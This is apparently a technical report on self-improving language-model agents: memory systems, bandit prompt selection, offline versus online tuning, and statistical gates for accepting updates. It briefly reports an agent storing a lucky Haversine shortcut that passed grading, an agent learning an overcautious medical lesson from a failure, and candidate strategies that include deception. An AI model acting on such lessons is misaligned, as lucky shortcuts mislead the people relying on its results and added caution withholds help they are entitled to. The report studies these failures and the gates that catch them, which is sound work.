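### Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank: adding without rewriting

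A system can avoid lossy rewrites by only adding to its memory. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) stores procedures called workflows. Each workflow describes its goal and lists a series of steps, each with the state of the web page, the reasoning and the action. The model that writes a workflow replaces specific details with placeholders, so a run in which the agent bought dry cat food yields a workflow for finding "{product-name}".

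After each task, a language model judges whether the run succeeded. If the verdict is yes, the system extracts workflows from the run and adds them to the memory. Later workflows can build on earlier ones. In a test on a map website, an agent using GPT-4 first learned to find a place by its name, then used those steps as the start of a workflow for finding a place's zip code. An error in the first workflow could spread to the second.

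An agent's performance therefore depends heavily on what enters its memory. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) compares rules for choosing which runs AgentDriver, a driving agent, stores. When the agent stored every run, or screened runs loosely, it fell increasingly behind a version whose memory contained only correct runs. With strict screening, it started slowly but caught up and moved ahead after roughly 2,000 runs.

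ReasoningBank, from Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, stores shorter and more general lessons, and it learns from failures as well as successes. A lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. From Monday's refund ticket, it might store:

- **Title:** Check for split deliveries
- **Description:** An order can arrive on more than one date.
- **Content:** Before applying the 30-day limit, look up the delivery date of every parcel in the order.

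For each new task, the system finds the most similar past tasks and puts their lessons in the agent's instructions. After the run, a model judge labels it a success or a failure, and the system extracts new lessons and adds them to the existing ones. The basic design doesn't revise or delete old lessons.

This protects bad lessons from collapse as well as good ones. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, found an example when they tested ReasoningBank with GPT-5-mini. The agent had to find distances on a map website, and when the site failed to load, the agent estimated them with the Haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere and ignores roads. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, so the agent stored the trick as a lesson. The earlier this happened in a run through the benchmark, the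 more often the agent retrieved the lesson and used it on later tasks. The researchers had given the system the true result of every task, so the lesson came from a correct grade for a method that worked only by luck, and better grading would not have prevented it.

Chance events like this make the agent's development less predictable. On one group of 180 tasks, the best and worst of three identical runs differed by 4.4 points without a memory and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank.

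### ACE: small edits to a list

ACE (Agentic Context Engineering) is the method that Zhang, Hu and colleagues designed to avoid context collapse. It keeps a playbook of separate entries, each with an identifier, a short piece of advice and two counters. An entry in the refund agent's playbook might read:

> **refund-014** (helpful 6, harmful 1): If an order arrived in several parcels, count the 30 days from the last one.

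ACE divides the work among three roles, which one model can fill:

1. The **Generator** attempts the task and marks which entries helped and which misled it.
2. The **Reflector** reads the run and any feedback, works out what went right or wrong, and extracts lessons. It can refine them over several rounds.
3. The **Curator** turns the lessons into a small set of new or changed entries.

Ordinary code then merges the edits into the playbook. It appends new entries and updates existing ones in place. It also removes near-duplicates, either after each edit or when the playbook outgrows the space available. The model never has to reproduce the whole playbook, so it can't wipe out 18,000 tokens by summarising them, and it writes much less text. On FiNER, a benchmark of labelling items in financial documents, ACE cost $2.90 to run online and Dynamic Cheatsheet cost $17.70.

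The counters record only what the agent judged helpful, so draft B would collect a "helpful" mark each time it pleased a customer. ACE prevents accidental erasure, but it also applies its edits without testing them first, so it can still spread a bad lesson.

### Learning which prompt to use

An agent that edits its playbook after every ticket rarely uses the same prompt twice, so it can't measure how well any one version works. Other methods keep a fixed set of options and learn from live traffic which to choose. Researchers call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. Each time, the system sees only the result of the option it picks.

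The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward lost by not using the best option from the start. If option $i$ has an average reward of $\mu_i$, the best option has an average of $\mu^*$, and the system uses option $I_t$ on task $t$, the expected regret after $n$ tasks is

$$\text{Regret}(n) = n\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mu_{I_t}.$$

The shop's current prompt decides 74% of tickets correctly, and a prompt containing draft B decides 68% correctly. The shop doesn't know these figures and wants to learn them from live tickets. It needs about 460 tickets on each prompt before the expected difference is twice its standard error. By then, draft B has caused about $460 \times 0.06 \approx 28$ extra wrong decisions. If the gap were 3 points instead of 6, the comparison would take about four times as many tickets and cause about twice as many extra errors.

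Never exploring also leads to mistakes. Draft A got six more tickets in every hundred right, and a shop that never tried anything new would keep getting those six wrong.

Bandit algorithms send fewer requests to bad prompts by shifting traffic toward better ones as evidence comes in. A common one, UCB (upper confidence bound), scores each prompt by its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, then picks the prompt with the highest score. The bonus shrinks as a prompt gets more use, so the algorithm soon stops choosing a clearly bad prompt but retries one it has rarely used.

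### Limiting the loss

Ordinary bandit algorithms can lose a lot early on, when they know least. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to experiment with its website but can never afford to fall more than 10% below its present revenue. They require that, at every time $t$,

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{I_s} \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the average reward of the existing option and $\alpha$ is the acceptable loss, here 0.1. The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is a budget for exploration.

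The Conservative UCB algorithm first picks an option as UCB would. It then makes a pessimistic estimate of what the budget would be after using that option. If the estimate is negative, it uses the existing option instead.

With the shop's current prompt at 74%, the floor is $0.9 \times 0.74 = 66.6\%$. Each ticket handled by the current prompt adds 0.074 to the budget. Until the shop has data on a new prompt, it must assume that the prompt gets every ticket wrong, which would take 0.666 from the budget per ticket. The current prompt must therefore handle nine tickets before the shop can try the new prompt on one. As the new prompt gets tickets right, the pessimistic estimate of its accuracy rises and the algorithm can use it more often.

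The guarantee is only as strict as the limit the shop chooses. Draft B's 68% is above the floor, so the limit alone would never stop the shop from using it. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.05 would raise the floor to 70.3%, but the shop could then experiment on only one in every 20 tickets at first.

The guarantee also holds only with high probability, and it applies only to expected rewards. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) studies a stricter rule that applies to the rewards actually received, for settings such as health care and investment where larger losses are unacceptable. Neither rule prevents the losses from falling mostly on one group of customers.

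The problem is harder when an agent's actions affect the situations it faces later. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that an experiment may create a situation in which even the baseline cannot quickly restore good performance. If customers discover that the refund agent believes any delivery date they give, false claims may keep coming after the shop restores the old prompt.

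### What OLIVIA and ALSO adapt

Two recent systems apply bandit methods to language model agents, and neither rewrites the agent's instructions. OLIVIA, from Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OLIVIA*, adapts how an agent scores the tools it could use next. The model, the prompt and the way the model generates its reasoning stay fixed. Just before the model names a tool, OLIVIA reads its hidden state, a vector $u$ of internal numbers that represents the task and the work so far. It scores each tool $a$ as

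$$\hat{\theta}_a^\top u + \alpha\sqrt{u^\top A_a^{-1} u}.$$

The first term predicts the reward from using the tool in this situation. The second is the bonus for uncertainty. $A_a$ summarises the situations in which the agent has already tried the tool, and $\alpha$ now sets how much to explore. OLIVIA picks the tool with the highest score, observes the reward and updates only that tool's numbers.

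This requires access to the model's internal state, which companies that sell models through an interface don't usually provide. The researchers tested two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B. The agent earned a reward whenever it picked a tool from a reference list of correct ones, and a live service would rarely have such a list.

ALSO, from Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ALSO*, adapts which of 12 fixed strategy instructions an agent follows. At each turn of a conversation, it appends one of them to the agent's persona, for example an instruction to acknowledge the other side's position before proposing a compromise. A small neural network predicts how well each strategy would do at that point in the conversation. ALSO adds the prediction $\hat{v}_k$ to a running score for strategy $k$ and chooses at random, favouring high scores:

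$$S_k \leftarrow 0.9\,S_k + \hat{v}_k, \qquad P(k) \propto e^{\eta S_k}.$$

Here $\eta$ sets how strongly it favours them. The factor of 0.9 halves the weight of old evidence about every seven turns. This matters because the other party also adapts, so a strategy that worked earlier may stop working. Only the small network and the running scores change during service.

Li and colleagues tested ALSO in simulated conversations between agents running on DeepSeek-V3.2, with another language model grading each turn. They don't claim a formal limit on regret. One safety advantage of a fixed menu is that a person can read and test every instruction in advance. That review matters because the researchers' examples of possible strategies include deception.

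### Where the feedback comes from

All of these methods depend on feedback, and live feedback is often late, biased or missing:

| Source | Typical delay | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Execution results | Seconds | A step can run without errors and still be the wrong step |
| User ratings | Minutes to days; many users never rate | They favour pleasing answers and the views of people who bother to rate |
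| Self-grading by a model | Seconds | The judge may share the agent's misunderstanding |
| Human review or later events | Hours to weeks | Reviewers see few tasks, often only those that drew complaints |

Execution results work best when a wrong answer causes a visible failure. On AppWorld, where faulty code produces an error, ACE improved DeepSeek-V3.1 without access to the correct answers. On FiNER, a financial labelling task, a wrong label causes no error. Without the correct answers, ACE lowered accuracy there from 70.7% to 67.3%. When ACE was given the correct answer after each attempt, accuracy rose to 76.7%. A refund payment is more like the FiNER task, since the payment software will send the money whether or not the customer is entitled to it.

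An agent can always grade its own work, but its grades can often be wrong. Ouyang and colleagues found that their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged 72.7% of shopping tasks correctly. ReasoningBank performed about equally well with simulated judges that were 70% to 90% accurate, but those judges made mistakes at random, while a real judge may repeat the same mistake.

Feedback that arrives only at the end of a task is also harder to learn from, because it doesn't show which step went wrong. In a simulation by Yu and colleagues, OLIVIA chose the best action 98% of the time when rewarded after every step, and 36% of the time when rewarded only at the end.

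The longer a bad lesson goes uncorrected, the more people it affects. If the shop handles 200 tickets a day and discovers wrongly paid refunds in a fortnightly audit, a bad lesson can influence 2,800 tickets before the first correction. By then the playbook may have changed hundreds of times, so the shop can trace the error only if it recorded which version handled each ticket.

An agent can learn the wrong lesson from timely and accurate feedback if the feedback doesn't include the reason it failed. Ye and colleagues describe a task on a shopping website in which a user with jaw bruxism (teeth grinding) asked to see something that might help. The agent failed because it advised seeing a dentist or doctor, when the expected answer was a product such as a mouth guard. When asked to learn from the failure, it stored a reminder to gather more details about the patient before giving medical guidance.

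## Does tuning before release or during service give better results?

Neither tuning before release nor tuning during service gives better results in general. Zhang and colleagues tested ACE, the playbook method, offline and online with the same model and kind of feedback, and the average scores differed by about a point. In other studies, learning during service sometimes improves an agent's results, sometimes makes no difference and sometimes makes them worse. Several of those studies compare the learning agent only with an untuned one, so they don't show whether offline tuning would have done better.

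### ACE in both arrangements

The tests used DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. ACE built its offline playbook from separate training tasks and its online playbook from the test tasks as the agent worked through them.

| Arrangement | Correct answers available while learning | Normal tasks completed | Harder tasks completed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned agent | – | 63.7% | 41.5% | 42.4 |
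| Offline | Yes | 76.2% | 57.3% | 59.4 |
| Offline | No | 75.0% | 54.4% | 57.2 |
| Online, from an empty playbook | No | 67.9% | 61.4% | 56.1 |
| Online, after an offline warm-up | No | 69.6% | 66.0% | 59.5 |

The average score is lower than the task columns alone would give because it also includes a stricter measure that counts a group of related tasks only if the agent completes all of them.

The paper's main online result is a score of 59.5, 17.1 points above the untuned agent. That run started with a playbook that ACE had already built offline, so the score reflects offline and online tuning combined. Online ACE scored 56.1 when it started from an empty playbook. The fairest comparison for that score is offline ACE's 57.2, since neither run had access to the correct answers.

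The two arrangements differed much more within each type of task. When neither had correct answers to learn from, offline ACE's completion rate was 7.1 percentage points higher than online ACE's on the normal tasks and 7.0 points lower on the harder ones. This is probably because the online agent could learn from the harder tasks as it worked through them, while the offline playbook contained only lessons from the training set.

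Online ACE also scored higher than offline ACE with two other models. Without correct answers, it averaged 65.8 against 61.3 on the normal tasks with GPT-5.1, and 42.2 against 39.4 on both types of task with GPT-OSS-120B. However, the paper doesn't specify whether these online runs had a warm-up, which added 3.4 points with DeepSeek-V3.1.

### What the two scores measure

The offline scores cover only the finished playbook, while the online scores average over every version the agent used. Suppose the refund agent improves steadily from 74% to 80% over its first 1,000 live tickets. Its online score is 77%, although its final playbook would score 80% offline. The 77% is the right figure for judging how customers fared, because it includes the mistakes the agent made while learning, but the decision whether to keep the playbook should be based on the 80%.

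The online agent also has an advantage in these tests because it learns from tasks in the same set that the benchmark grades. The offline agent, in turn, benefits from up to five passes through its training tasks. When Zhang and colleagues limited offline ACE to a single pass, its average fell from 59.4 to 56.8, even though it had access to the correct answers. A live agent can't repeat a ticket because the customer has already received a reply.

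A cleaner comparison would freeze both playbooks at the end and test them on tasks that neither agent had seen.

### When the agent cannot tell whether it was right

The financial benchmarks show a larger difference. On FiNER, where online ACE lost 3.4 points without the correct answers, offline ACE without them roughly matched the untuned model:

| | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 70.7% | 67.5% |
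| Offline, with correct answers | 78.3% | 85.5% |
| Offline, without | 71.1% | 83.0% |
| Online, with correct answers | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| Online, without | 67.3% | 78.5% |

On FiNER, having the correct answers mattered more than the timing. Withholding them lowered the score by 7.2 points offline and 9.4 online, while moving from offline to online lowered it by 1.6 points with answers and 3.8 without. Timing mattered more on Formula, which involves financial calculations. ACE improved a lot there even without answers, and the offline versions scored 4.5 to 9 points higher than the online ones.

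The loss on FiNER also depended on the model. Without answers, online ACE beat the untuned model by 1.7 points with GPT-5.1, 3.9 with GPT-OSS-120B and 1.1 with Llama 3.3 70B. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites its whole memory after each task, scored 2.4 to 10.8 points below the untuned baseline with all four models.

ACE can tolerate some bad lessons. In an offline test on FiNER, Zhang and colleagues instructed the model that extracts lessons to produce harmful ones at fixed intervals. ACE scored 76.1% when one update in five was harmful and 66.7%, below the untuned model, when every update was. An agent that misunderstands a rule is closer to the second case, because it will make the same mistake whenever the rule comes up.

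### The order in which tasks arrive

An offline loop can process its training tasks in any order, but a live agent has to learn from requests as they arrive. In August 2026, Ye and colleagues at Salesforce tested how much this matters by running two memory systems, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, on three benchmarks of web tasks with GPT-5-mini. They repeated each experiment three times and, on two of the benchmarks, also shuffled the tasks into two new orders.

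On WebArena, which has 812 tasks, success rates were:

| | Default order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| ReasoningBank | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

The same agent without a memory scored 54.8%, and task order doesn't affect it because it treats each task separately. Compared with that agent, ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points higher in the default order and an average of 4.5 points lower when the tasks were shuffled. The gain may be due to chance, since it was not statistically significant after three runs or six. The loss is harder to dismiss, and ReasoningBank also scored below the no-memory agent on shuffled tasks with GPT-OSS-120B (by 3.6 points) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (by 1.0).

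The default order seems to help because it starts with easy tasks. In two of the three task sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the no-memory agent solved about 75% of the first tasks and under 40% of tasks after the 150th. A learning agent can collect sound lessons from early successes before it meets harder work, but customers don't sort their requests by difficulty. However, order didn't always matter. On VisualWebArena, where tasks also involve images, ReasoningBank scored slightly above the no-memory agent in all three orders.

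Learning also made results less predictable. Ye and colleagues measured the spread between identical runs for both memory systems on 12 groups of tasks. Adding a memory increased the spread in 17 of 24 cases, and by more than half in 11 of those. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread. The effect also varies between models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ReasoningBank increased the spread in only 5 of 12 cases.

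A team working offline can use this variation by building several playbooks and releasing the one that does best on held-out tasks. A live agent gets only one sequence of customers, so the team can't test whether a different sequence would have produced a better playbook.

Ye and colleagues read the stored lessons and found that many didn't fit the agent's situation. For example, the agent could only use a browser, but the lessons repeatedly included advice to call APIs. The researchers then gave the model that writes lessons the grading rubric for each task, reports of whether each click had worked, and a list of kinds of advice to avoid. By their calculation, these additions recovered 31% of the lost performance. In both shuffled orders, the agent still did worse than it did with no memory, and the researchers don't know what caused the rest of the loss.

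They also tried a more flexible system, in which a second agent reads each run and edits a set of memory files, including the main agent's prompt. On a benchmark of office software tasks, the overall success rate fell from 24.5% to 22.3% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 30.5% to 29.7% with GPT-5.4-mini.

### Tasks with little in common

Hu's July 2026 thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, tests whether ACE's gains on AppWorld extend to more varied work. AppWorld's tasks are related and use the same apps repeatedly, so a lesson about one app is likely to be useful again. On Toolathlon, a harder benchmark with a wider mix of tools and tasks, ACE did not consistently improve on agents that didn't learn.

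Hu also tried to improve the learning process by letting the model that writes the lessons keep notes from one task to the next. One version started with notes from offline retries. Neither version reliably beat the ordinary ACE-style agent on AppWorld. In an experiment with a smaller model, the version with notes produced a much larger playbook and performed worse.

To understand the result on Toolathlon, Hu built an automated audit and applied it to 74 tasks that agents often failed. The audit found problems with the benchmark in all 74 tasks and mistakes by the agent in 35. In the other 39, it established no fault by the agent, but an agent learning in service would still have received a failing grade and looked for something to change. This makes learning from failure difficult. Because Hu selected tasks that agents often failed, these figures don't estimate how many of Toolathlon's tasks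 are faulty.

An offline dataset can contain faulty tests too, but engineers have time to audit it before the agent learns from it, and they can correct a bad test and rerun the loop.

### Freezing a memory or letting it keep learning

A team that has built a memory before release still has to decide whether to let the agent update it afterwards. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DELTAMEM*, compared both options. Their system, DeltaMem, stores a general lesson and then records only what differs in each new variant of the task. The researchers built memories on training tasks and tested them with DeepSeek-V4-flash on two text simulations, one of household chores (ALFWorld) and one of science experiments (ScienceWorld). Separately, they ran agents that learned online from an empty memory. Scores out of 100 were:

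| | Online from empty | Pre-built, frozen | Pre-built, still updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ALFWorld** (no memory: 70.7) | | | |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 64.3 | 70.7 | 67.1 |
| ReasoningBank | 74.3 | 74.3 | 73.6 |
| DeltaMem | 85.0 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| **ScienceWorld** (no memory: 77.2) | | | |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 80.5 | 83.2 | 82.0 |
| ReasoningBank | 79.4 | 73.6 | 75.0 |
| DeltaMem | 85.0 | 82.8 | 83.7 |

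Letting a pre-built memory keep updating made little difference. It helped in two of the six comparisons, hurt in three and changed nothing in one, and the largest effect was 3.6 points. ReasoningBank's loss on ALFWorld was one task out of 140. Tan and colleagues suggest that Agent Workflow Memory got worse on ALFWorld because new updates conflicted with the existing workflows, whereas DeltaMem adds new entries without overwriting old ones.

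Building a memory in advance had a larger and less consistent effect. It helped Agent Workflow Memory on both benchmarks, as the warm-up had helped ACE. But DeltaMem did better starting with an empty memory, and ReasoningBank with a pre-built memory scored below the no-memory agent on ScienceWorld. A team should therefore compare a warm-up with an empty memory before relying on it.

These tests also favour freezing, because the test tasks were the same kinds as the training tasks. They don't measure how well a frozen memory would work after the agent's tasks changed.

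### A shared prompt with corrections for one task

An agent can also correct its work during service without changing how it handles the next request. In *HERO*, Lu, Ossowski and colleagues (2026) tuned a prompt offline for writing database queries and Python functions, then froze it. During each test task, GPT-5 could run its program, examine the output or error, look up solved training examples and revise the program up to three times. It kept a revision only if the program passed the available checks and the model judged that the evidence supported the change. This is not online adaptation, because nothing learned on one task is carried over to the next.

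Across four benchmarks, the tuned prompt raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, and the corrections added another 2.0. When Lu and colleagues also added Dynamic Cheatsheet's shared memory to the same tuned prompt, accuracy fell on all four benchmarks, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The smaller drops are within normal variation between runs, but there was no sign that the shared memory helped.

This approach depends on the agent being able to check its work. A program produces an error or output that the agent can inspect, and the refund agent could similarly check its decision against the delivery records before replying. If it misreads the records, one customer gets the wrong answer, but the prompt does not change.

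### When the model changes

A company may replace its agent's model several times a year. A tuned prompt contains advice based on the old model's mistakes, and some of it may not help the new model. For example, if the old model often miscounted days, the refund prompt might tell it to write out every date, which would waste time with a model that counts correctly.

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence of how closely a prompt depends on its model. After every six updates to a model's weights, the method uses GEPA to revise the previous prompts for the changed model. On difficult fact-checking tasks with Qwen3-8B, the trained model scored 21.2% with its revised prompts and 11.6% with the original prompt. The original model scored 10.6% with the revised prompts. On mathematics problems, almost all the improvement came from the weights.

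The fact-checking result shows that a prompt can work much better with the model it developed alongside. Tiwari and colleagues moved the prompts back to an earlier, weaker model, so the result doesn't show how much benefit a prompt loses in an upgrade. In the GEPA transfer test, which is closer to an upgrade, GPT-4.1 mini gained about three-quarters as much from prompts written for Qwen3 8B as from prompts written for GPT-4.1 mini, so re-tuning would have added about 3 points. Lu and colleagues also warn that prompts may need optimising again when the model changes.

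A playbook that an agent wrote in service has the same problem, because its lessons come from the old model's runs. The agent can update it, but customers receive outdated advice until it does. If the shop has a graded dataset, it can run the new model on its stored tickets with the old prompt, a plain prompt and a re-tuned one, and choose between them before switching models.

### When each arrangement does better

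Offline tuning suits work that recurs in a stable form, because the stored tasks then resemble future ones and the agent can apply its lessons from the first customer onward. Learning in service also needs some repetition, since a lesson is useless if no similar task follows. Learning in service has the greatest advantage when the agent needs information that doesn't exist before release.

Xu and Wang (2026), in *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning*, found a large difference of this kind with Qwen3-8B. Their system, MemCryst, starts with an empty memory and stores both facts and procedures. It raised the score on one benchmark of questions about earlier conversations from 7.5% to 74.2%. On mathematics and programming problems, where past tasks contain little that the model needs, the average rose only from 50.0% to 51.8%. A prompt written before release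 cannot include what customers say afterwards. The refund agent may need to remember that a customer has already sent photographs of a damaged item, but it can store that fact without changing its rules for anyone else.

Learning in service also has an advantage when the work changes or mixes different kinds of task, provided the agent uses each lesson only in the field it came from. Xu and Wang gave MemCryst 1,018 questions interleaved from five fields, with each stored record restricted to its own field, and the average score rose from 28.3% to 44.5%. Even on a single kind of task, in ALFWorld, three of the four rival memory systems scored 2.7 to 7.2 points below the agent with no memory.

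Tuning during service helps most when feedback is fast, because the agent can apply what it learns to the next task. If the refund shop finds out which decisions were wrong only through its fortnightly audit, updating the live agent immediately is only a few days faster than periodic re-tuning, which leaves time to test the change first.

A strong starting agent has less to gain from learning and more to lose. Suppose an agent handles a share $p$ of tasks correctly, and a new lesson fixes a fraction $f$ of its failures but breaks a fraction $b$ of its successes. The change in its success rate is

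$$\Delta = (1-p)f - pb,$$

so the lesson helps only if $f/b > p/(1-p)$. For an agent that is right half the time, the lesson needs only to fix a larger fraction than it breaks. At the refund agent's 74%, the fraction fixed must be almost three times the fraction broken, and at 95% it must be 19 times.

Published results fit this pattern. In the original experiments, ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on 684 WebArena tasks from 46.7% to 53.9%. Ye and colleagues' agent, using GPT-5-mini, scored 55.3% before it had learned anything, and adding memory then helped little or lowered the score. As agents improve, a larger share of plausible lessons will make them worse, which strengthens the case for measuring both fractions on stored tasks before using a lesson.

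## How much can a gate guarantee, and how does repeated use weaken it?

A gate can limit how often an agent adopts a useless or harmful change, but a test on 100 tasks sets only a loose limit. The limit gets looser each time developers test another draft on the same tasks. An agent that updates itself every day therefore needs much stronger evidence for each update than one its developers re-tune twice a year. Statistical methods can keep the overall risk fixed, but they need more graded tasks than a small shop is likely to have, and they reject many good changes.

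### What 100 tickets can show

Suppose the refund agent's true accuracy is 80%. Its score on 100 random tickets has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04,$$

or 4 points, so any score from 72 to 88 would be unremarkable.

Picking the best of several drafts adds a further error. If 20 prompts are all exactly 80% accurate and the shop scores each one on a different set of 100 tickets, the highest score will average about 87%, so the shop would see a 7-point improvement that doesn't exist. Scoring every prompt on the same tickets narrows the spread of scores, but the winner's score still tends to overstate its accuracy. This is why the shop kept its 100 gate tickets separate from the 50 it used to choose between drafts. In an image classification example from *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the best of three retrained models beat its predecessor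 by 0.43 points on the images used to choose it, but scored 0.02 points below the predecessor on 25,000 draws from a separate pool.

Small losses are very hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 80% to 78%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the shop would need

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.78 \times 0.22)}{0.02^2} \approx 6{,}500$$

runs of each version on separate samples of tickets.

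Running both versions on the same tickets requires far fewer tickets than testing them on separate samples, because neither version can get an easier sample by luck. Only the tickets on which the two versions' results differ help show which is better. If a draft fixes 2% of tickets and breaks 4%, about 1,170 tickets are enough to detect the 2-point loss. The reduction is smaller if the agent's results vary between runs even when nothing has changed.

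Draft A fixed eight of the 100 gate tickets and broke two. If the draft were useless, each of those ten changes would have been equally likely to be a fix or a break, and the probability of eight or more fixes would be 56/1024, or 5.5%. This is decent evidence that the draft helps, though it just misses the customary 5% threshold.

The shop's gate is less strict than that, since it accepts any draft that raises the total and breaks no more than three tickets. A useless draft that changes ten results at random would pass 17% of the time, and a shop that tested one such draft a month would have a 90% chance of releasing at least one within a year. Even the draft that breaks 4% of tickets and fixes 2% would pass about one time in seven.

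### What a reused test set gives away

The monthly calculation assumes fresh tickets each time. If the shop reuses the same 100 tickets, the verdicts start to shape the prompt. The proposer never sees the tickets, but it builds each draft on the edits that passed, and some of those passed only because they suited those 100.

A count of the possible outcomes gives a limit on the damage. If the proposer tests 50 drafts in turn and learns only whether each one passed, there are at most $2^{50}$ sequences of verdicts, and each sequence leads to one final prompt. When the verdicts can lead to $N$ different prompts, then with 95% probability the final prompt's score on $n$ tickets exceeds its true accuracy by no more than

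$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln 20}{2n}}.$$

With 100 tickets, this limit is 12 points for a single prompt fixed in advance and 43 points after 50 verdicts. If at most three of the 50 drafts pass, only 20,876 sequences of verdicts are possible and the limit is 25 points. These are worst cases, but they show why a gate that passes few drafts reveals less information.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested a loop that scores every prompt edit on the same 40 problems and keeps any edit that raises the score. In June 2026, a proposer edited the prompts of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters as they solved school arithmetic problems. There was no large improvement to find, but the loop still adopted 13 to 21 edits per run. On 120 fresh problems, 72% to 100% of those edits brought no improvement. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, while the largest lost none. These models are tiny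 by current standards, so the frequency of useless edits is more likely to carry over to larger models than the loss of accuracy is.

Two methods from 2015 reduce the leak by revealing less. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *The reusable holdout*, compare a draft's score on the training tasks with its score on the held-out tasks. If the two roughly agree, their algorithm returns the training score, which the proposer could have calculated anyway. If they disagree, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget of $B$ such answers. The comparison also includes noise, so the proposer can't work out the held-out score from the decision itself. To keep $m$ answers within $\tau$ of the truth, the held-out set needs a size of order

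$$n \sim \frac{\sqrt{B}\,\ln m}{\tau^2},$$

leaving out constants and smaller factors. The number of questions hardly matters, because it appears only inside a logarithm. The number of times the loop overfits matters more. Even without the constants, 50 questions with a budget of four and a tolerance of 5 points call for about 3,000 tickets.

Blum and Hardt's method, in *The Ladder*, was designed for machine learning contests with public leaderboards. It announces a new score only when an entry beats the previous best by more than a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the old score, so entrants can't learn from small chance differences. After $k$ entries, the error in the best announced score is at most of order

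$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

For 50 drafts, the bound is 5 points with 100,000 test cases and 44 points with 100, again ignoring constants. This bound is useless to the refund shop, but the shop can still follow the method by requiring a minimum improvement and withholding exact gate scores from the proposer.

### Fifty updates in a row

An agent that learns in service may pass through a gate many times a week. Suppose it proposes 50 useless updates and each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

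$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%,$$

and on average the agent adopts 2.5 of them.

Testing each update at 0.1% instead would bring the risk for the whole series back to 5%, but the developers would have to know in advance that there will be 50. Wu and colleagues avoid this by giving the $k$-th test an error limit of

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

These limits add up to no more than $\delta$, however long the agent runs. With $\delta$ at 5%, the limit is 2.5% for the first update, 0.045% for the tenth and 0.002% for the fiftieth. The chance of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement is then at most 5%, provided each test is valid for the draft being tested. One way to ensure this is to draw a new random sample after the draft is final.

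The later limits are so strict that useful updates also fail. Wu and colleagues calculated how often their test would accept an update that wins 55% of its comparisons with the current version, given at most 512 comparisons. It would accept the update 28.7% of the time at a 5% limit and 4.6% of the time at the tenth update's limit, where no test could exceed 14.6%. They also proved that if the evidence available for each update is bounded in a certain sense, the agent will adopt only a finite number of updates, even if it runs forever.

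In one of their simulated tasks, adopting any update that did better on eight trial cases led to at least one bad adoption in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. Adding a test with the shrinking limits reduced this to zero but required 8.9 times as much evaluation. An ordinary 5% test of each update also had no bad adoptions and needed less evaluation. In four other simulations, the shrinking limits cut the share of runs with a bad adoption from between 3% and 4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the adoptions they prevented were of edits with no effect, and the system ended up performing worse because they also rejected more of the useful edits. The shrinking limits therefore make most sense where one harmful update would do serious damage.

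### Checking after every ticket

Developers of a live agent want to stop a test as soon as the answer is clear, but an ordinary test is valid only if they check the results once, at a sample size chosen in advance. If they check a standard 5% test ten times as results come in, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%, and with unlimited checking a false alarm is eventually certain.

PACE (short for Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation) uses a test that stays valid however often anyone checks it. It runs both versions on each task and bets on the new one, starting with a stake of 1. Tasks on which the versions tie don't count. After any other task, the stake $E$ becomes

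$$E \leftarrow E\,\big(1 + \lambda(2w-1)\big),$$

where $w$ is 1 if the new version was right and 0 if the old one was. With $\lambda = 0.5$, each fix multiplies the stake by 1.5 and each regression halves it. If the new version is no better, the bet is at best fair, so the stake doesn't grow on average. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. For a 5% limit, PACE adopts the change once the stake reaches 20.

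Draft A's eight fixes and two regressions give $1.5^8 \times 0.5^2 \approx 6.4$, so PACE would reject the draft unless all eight fixes came before either regression. In that case the stake would have reached 25.6 and the test would have ended with the draft accepted. If draft A kept fixing four tickets for each one it broke, about 160 tickets would typically be enough for it to pass. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the stake tends to shrink unless at least 63% of the changed results are fixes, so a draft that fixes three tickets for every two it breaks will usually fail no matter how many tickets the shop runs. A smaller bet would allow the test to detect that improvement, but slowly.

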